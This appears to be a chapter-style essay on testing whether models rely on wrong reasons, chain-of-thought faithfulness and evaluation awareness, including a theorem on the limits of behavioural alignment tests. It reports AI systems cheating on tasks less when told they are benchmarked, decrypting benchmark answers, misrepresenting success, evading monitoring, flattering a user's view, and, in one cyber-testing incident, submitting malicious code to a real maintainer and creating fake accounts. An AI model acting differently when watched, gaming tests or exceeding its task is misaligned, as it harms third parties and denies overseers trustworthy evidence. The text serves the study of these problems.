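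*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains one model to write reasoning, which a second, fixed model uses to produce the answer. The first model gets a higher reward when its reasoning is good and measurably helps the second. Rewarding both worked better than rewarding only the final result. The method gives good evidence that the reasoning affects the answer, though it doesn't show how the first model came up with the reasoning.

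Trainers sometimes want a model to admit a wrong reason, even if the model keeps using it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer. They rewarded reasoning that allowed a second model to predict what the first would have answered without the cue. In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut after her husband had said he was saving it, and the prompt added that the user thought it wasn't wrong. Before this training, the model agreed with the user but didn't mention the user's opinion. Afterwards, it explained why eating the doughnut was wrong, then said it would change its answer to match the user's view.

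On one set of logic questions, the second model had detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Detection also improved for new cues that favoured an answer, but it improved little for cues that argued against one, even when the researchers trained on such cues. Hase and Potts say that a trained model may still rely on the cues. The training helps someone checking the model see the wrong reason and reject the answer, but it doesn't remove the reason.

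### A preference, not a proof

Defenders of explanation-based training can reply that nobody offered it as a proof. Ross and colleagues described their penalty as a bias against particular rules, and kept it soft partly because people may mark the wrong features. The penalty makes some strategies less likely even before anyone tests the finished model. It can be useful even if it sometimes fails, as long as users don't treat a low penalty as proof that the model is right for the right reasons.

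They can also check the model with an explanation method that wasn't used in training, ideally one with different weaknesses. Another method based on the slope at one point would fail to detect the effect of the mark on the X-ray, whereas removing the mark would reveal its full effect. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, training with gradients improved other gradient-based explanations most, and had weaker and less consistent effects on methods that alter the picture. GradMask did pass such a check on enlarged hearts. Viviano and colleagues found the important regions by covering parts of each X-ray, and GradMask raised their overlap with the marked region from 0.41 to 0.50.

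The defenders' best evidence is success under changed conditions, because it doesn't depend on any explanation method. On the digits with random squares, Ross and colleagues' penalized network did as well as a network that had never been given squares, which is strong evidence that the penalized network had largely stopped using them. But HINT and SCR also succeeded under changed conditions, and Shrestha and colleagues got the same improvement from random annotations. Such success can show that a model relies less on a wrong reason without showing that it has learned the intended one.

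### Results that would show a wrong reason is gone

A fall in the penalty is not enough. The following results together would be good evidence that a model no longer relies on a particular cue:

- Adding, removing or reversing the whole cue almost never changes the answer, including for confident predictions and unusual cases. Testers should also change any other features that could reveal the cue.
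- The model does no better than chance when it receives the cue alone, and stays accurate when it receives only the proper evidence. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) applies a similar test to individual questions. The answer should stay the same when only the relevant objects remain, and change when only the irrelevant ones do.
- When the cue is random, the model is as accurate as one trained on data without it. This guards against a model that ignores the cue because it has stopped using most of its input.

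To give the annotations the credit, researchers would also have to show that the same training with random or reversed annotations does worse.

These tests cover only the cue that someone chose to test. They would also miss the roundabout model's use of x2, so a user who objects to it still has to look inside the model.

A language model's written reasoning can't replace these tests. The cues Hase and Potts used for training originally changed about 35% of one model's answers to general-knowledge questions. We could conclude that training had removed the model's reliance on such cues only if both these cues and new ones now changed almost none of its answers, whatever the model wrote about them.

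## What changes when a model can tell it is being tested

A test can help predict whether a model will rely on a cue in later use only if the model behaves the same way during the test and afterwards. That was a safe assumption for the pneumonia networks, because a patient's record looked the same whether a researcher or a hospital had sent it. It is less safe for language models, because test inputs often contain signs that they are tests, such as an implausible story or a question in the style of a well-known benchmark.

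### A theorem about alignment tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asked what tests can establish about a model that may respond to such signs. The tests are for *alignment*, which is roughly whether a model pursues the goals and respects the limits its developers intended, including when nobody is checking. A hypothesis about a model's alignment specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction. The result uses these terms:

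- An *evaluation regime* is a fixed testing procedure, such as a benchmark. Testers who use it can observe only a limited set of interactions.
- The *signal* is anything the model can observe that tends to go with being in that regime. It might be an announcement or just the format of the questions, and it doesn't have to identify a test with certainty. A model is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on the signal.
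- The *indistinguishability set* contains every hypothesis that gives all the possible test results the same probabilities as the true hypothesis does.

According to the theorem, no test in the regime can identify the true hypothesis under these assumptions:

1. Testers observe the model only in a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible hypotheses include some on which the model's behaviour depends on the signal.
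3. Two different hypotheses agree on every interaction in the regime and disagree on some interactions outside it.

If two models give every response the same probability in every interaction that testers can observe, then each possible set of test results is equally likely with either model. No way of interpreting the results can therefore tell the models apart better than chance.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which says in effect that the space of hypotheses contains models that agree under test and differ elsewhere. If that is true, the conclusion follows even without the second assumption. Santos-Grueiro accepts that testers might identify the right hypothesis if they could rule out such models, for example because a design was too simple to represent its context. Similarly, under Moore's theorem about machines, an experimenter can identify a machine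 once they know a limit on its number of states.

To show that the assumption can hold for a real language model, Santos-Grueiro trained a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters to respond one way when its instructions announced a test and another way when they announced real use. The model did this perfectly on new questions but mostly failed when the announcements were worded differently. The experiment shows that such models can exist, but not that they are common. Santos-Grueiro also takes it as a reply to people who expect training's preference for simple functions to rule out such models, since ordinary training on about 1,500 examples was enough to produce one. But those examples explicitly rewarded the switch, so the result doesn't show how often training would produce it without that reward.

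### Why more tests of the same kind may not help

Finite tests can't settle which rule a model follows, but if the tested cases are a large random sample, they put a likely limit on how often the model departs from a given rule. This reasoning fails if the model responds to signs of testing, because the tests then leave out the cases where it behaves differently.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge over the lava in the tests, but they are there only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Each agent made 100,000 trips in each setting.

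| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Another million trips with guardrails would not help tell the agents apart, but a few dozen without them would be enough, because the agents behave differently when there are no guardrails.

A model can have this problem without planning to deceive anyone. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that uses the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. That is an ordinary shortcut, like the grey square in the digit classifier, and the theorem applies to it equally.

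Testers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to tell from real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between the two:

largest difference in probability ≤ √(2 × information in the signal)

The information is in *nats*, the natural-logarithm version of bits, and the formula assumes that tests and real use are equally common. A signal that lets a model guess correctly 60% of the time whether it is being tested carries about 0.02 nats, so the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most about 20 percentage points between tests and real use. To lower that limit to 1 point, testers would have to keep the model from guessing correctly more than about 50.5% of the time, which is a demanding standard. Even a 1-point difference may be too much for a serious kind of misbehaviour.

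### How often models notice

Other researchers usually use "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model notices a test, whether or not its behaviour changes. They find high rates of it in leading models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

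Anthropic's own figure is lower, but its criterion is stricter. The company used interpretability tools to look for signs inside the model that it was treating an automated audit as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the model's system card that Anthropic found strong enough evidence of this in 43% of the audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. The article criticises Anthropic for not reporting how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

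Within months, Chinese models went from detecting almost no tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

A high rate of suspicion in tests doesn't by itself show that a model can tell tests from real use. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of real conversations too, its suspicion wouldn't help distinguish them from tests. Testers need both rates, and the rate in real use is harder to get.

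Evaluators can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. Using the models' internal activations, the probe could distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty test gave no sign that it suspected a test. Models also weren't noticeably more likely to mention being tested on the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like.

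### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model can notice every test and still behave as it does in real use. There is evidence that many models come close to this. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Sheshadri and colleagues compared how often 25 models complied with requests in different contexts. The gap was above 1% in only five models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of openly available models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. But it also describes an earlier experiment in which similar changes to the reasoning altered how often models acted covertly.

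*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers in a task about donations. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task, and its author calls the results tentative. If they hold up, a tester who announced the test would have thought Fable 5.2 about five times as honest as it was.

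If telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour, the model wasn't already behaving as it does in an obvious test. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because being tested may not affect how the model behaves, or the model may already have identified the situation as a test.

Awareness can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the evaluation's correct purpose shifted their success rates substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose shifted the rates in the opposite direction. So what a model thinks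 a test measures may matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

Recognizing the test sometimes gives a model another way to get the right answer. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The answers it gave were correct, but they weren't evidence that it was good at searching.

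### When a model thinks real people are simulated

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to work out what a model's suspicion that it is being tested contributes to its behaviour. UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but left the model connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer and created fake accounts to push for its acceptance. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real harm resulted.

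In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation to test whether the model had attacked because it thought everything was part of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its belief that the people were simulated may therefore have been an excuse rather than the reason it attacked. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between having a reason and acting on it.

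XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the investigations and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Either training had improved the models or they had realized they were being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the tests, but they differ on what the models would do when they had no reason to suspect a test.

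### What testers can still learn

Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns models that pass behavioural tests, and the paper doesn't conclude that such tests are useless. A model that fails one has shown that it can misbehave, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model suspected a simulation. Otherwise, almost any failure by a model as suspicious as Mythos 5.2 could be explained away.

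A pass is also evidence about how a model behaves under the conditions tested. The agent that is careful only with guardrails is safe wherever there are guardrails, so a user who could always provide them would have nothing to fear from it. But the tests alone can't show that the agent is safe without them.

Testing models on real conversations narrows this gap. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had a then-unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. The model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as models do in real use, and much less often than in conventional evaluations.

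The team used these replies to forecast how often models would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with the real rates. Most were within a factor of two to five. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed substantially, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than simply assuming the same rate of misbehaviour as the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories. Its worst forecast, for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Such large errors seem to have happened mainly because the replay didn't reproduce the real environment closely enough, including the tools that models use.

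Replayed conversations can't show what a model would do in a situation no earlier user created. Outsiders also have trouble using the method, because conversations are private and, as OpenAI acknowledges, companies usually can't share them. Public collections are a partial substitute. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues got weaker but still useful forecasts from one, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming assistants. In about 2% of those sessions, an assistant seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring.

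Monitoring deployed models also works only if the monitors can recognize misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Santos-Grueiro suggests recording a model's internal state along with its answers, because the internal state can provide evidence that behaviour can't. A model that checks whether it is being tested before deciding how to act has to represent the result somewhere.

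Anthropic researchers found features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more prominent during alignment training, some of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. We would expect this if some of the model's good behaviour had depended on suspecting a test, a dependence that no ordinary test score could have revealed. But a feature for suspicious content might also help a model recognize a harmful request, in which case suppressing it would cause misbehaviour whether or not the model suspected a test.

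Inspection has the same limits here as it did with circuits, including the difficulty of showing that a model doesn't use something. Researchers can at least check their methods on models when they know which prompts those models classify as tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model built for this purpose. It is trained not to mention tests in its reasoning, but a marker shows which prompts it has classified as tests.
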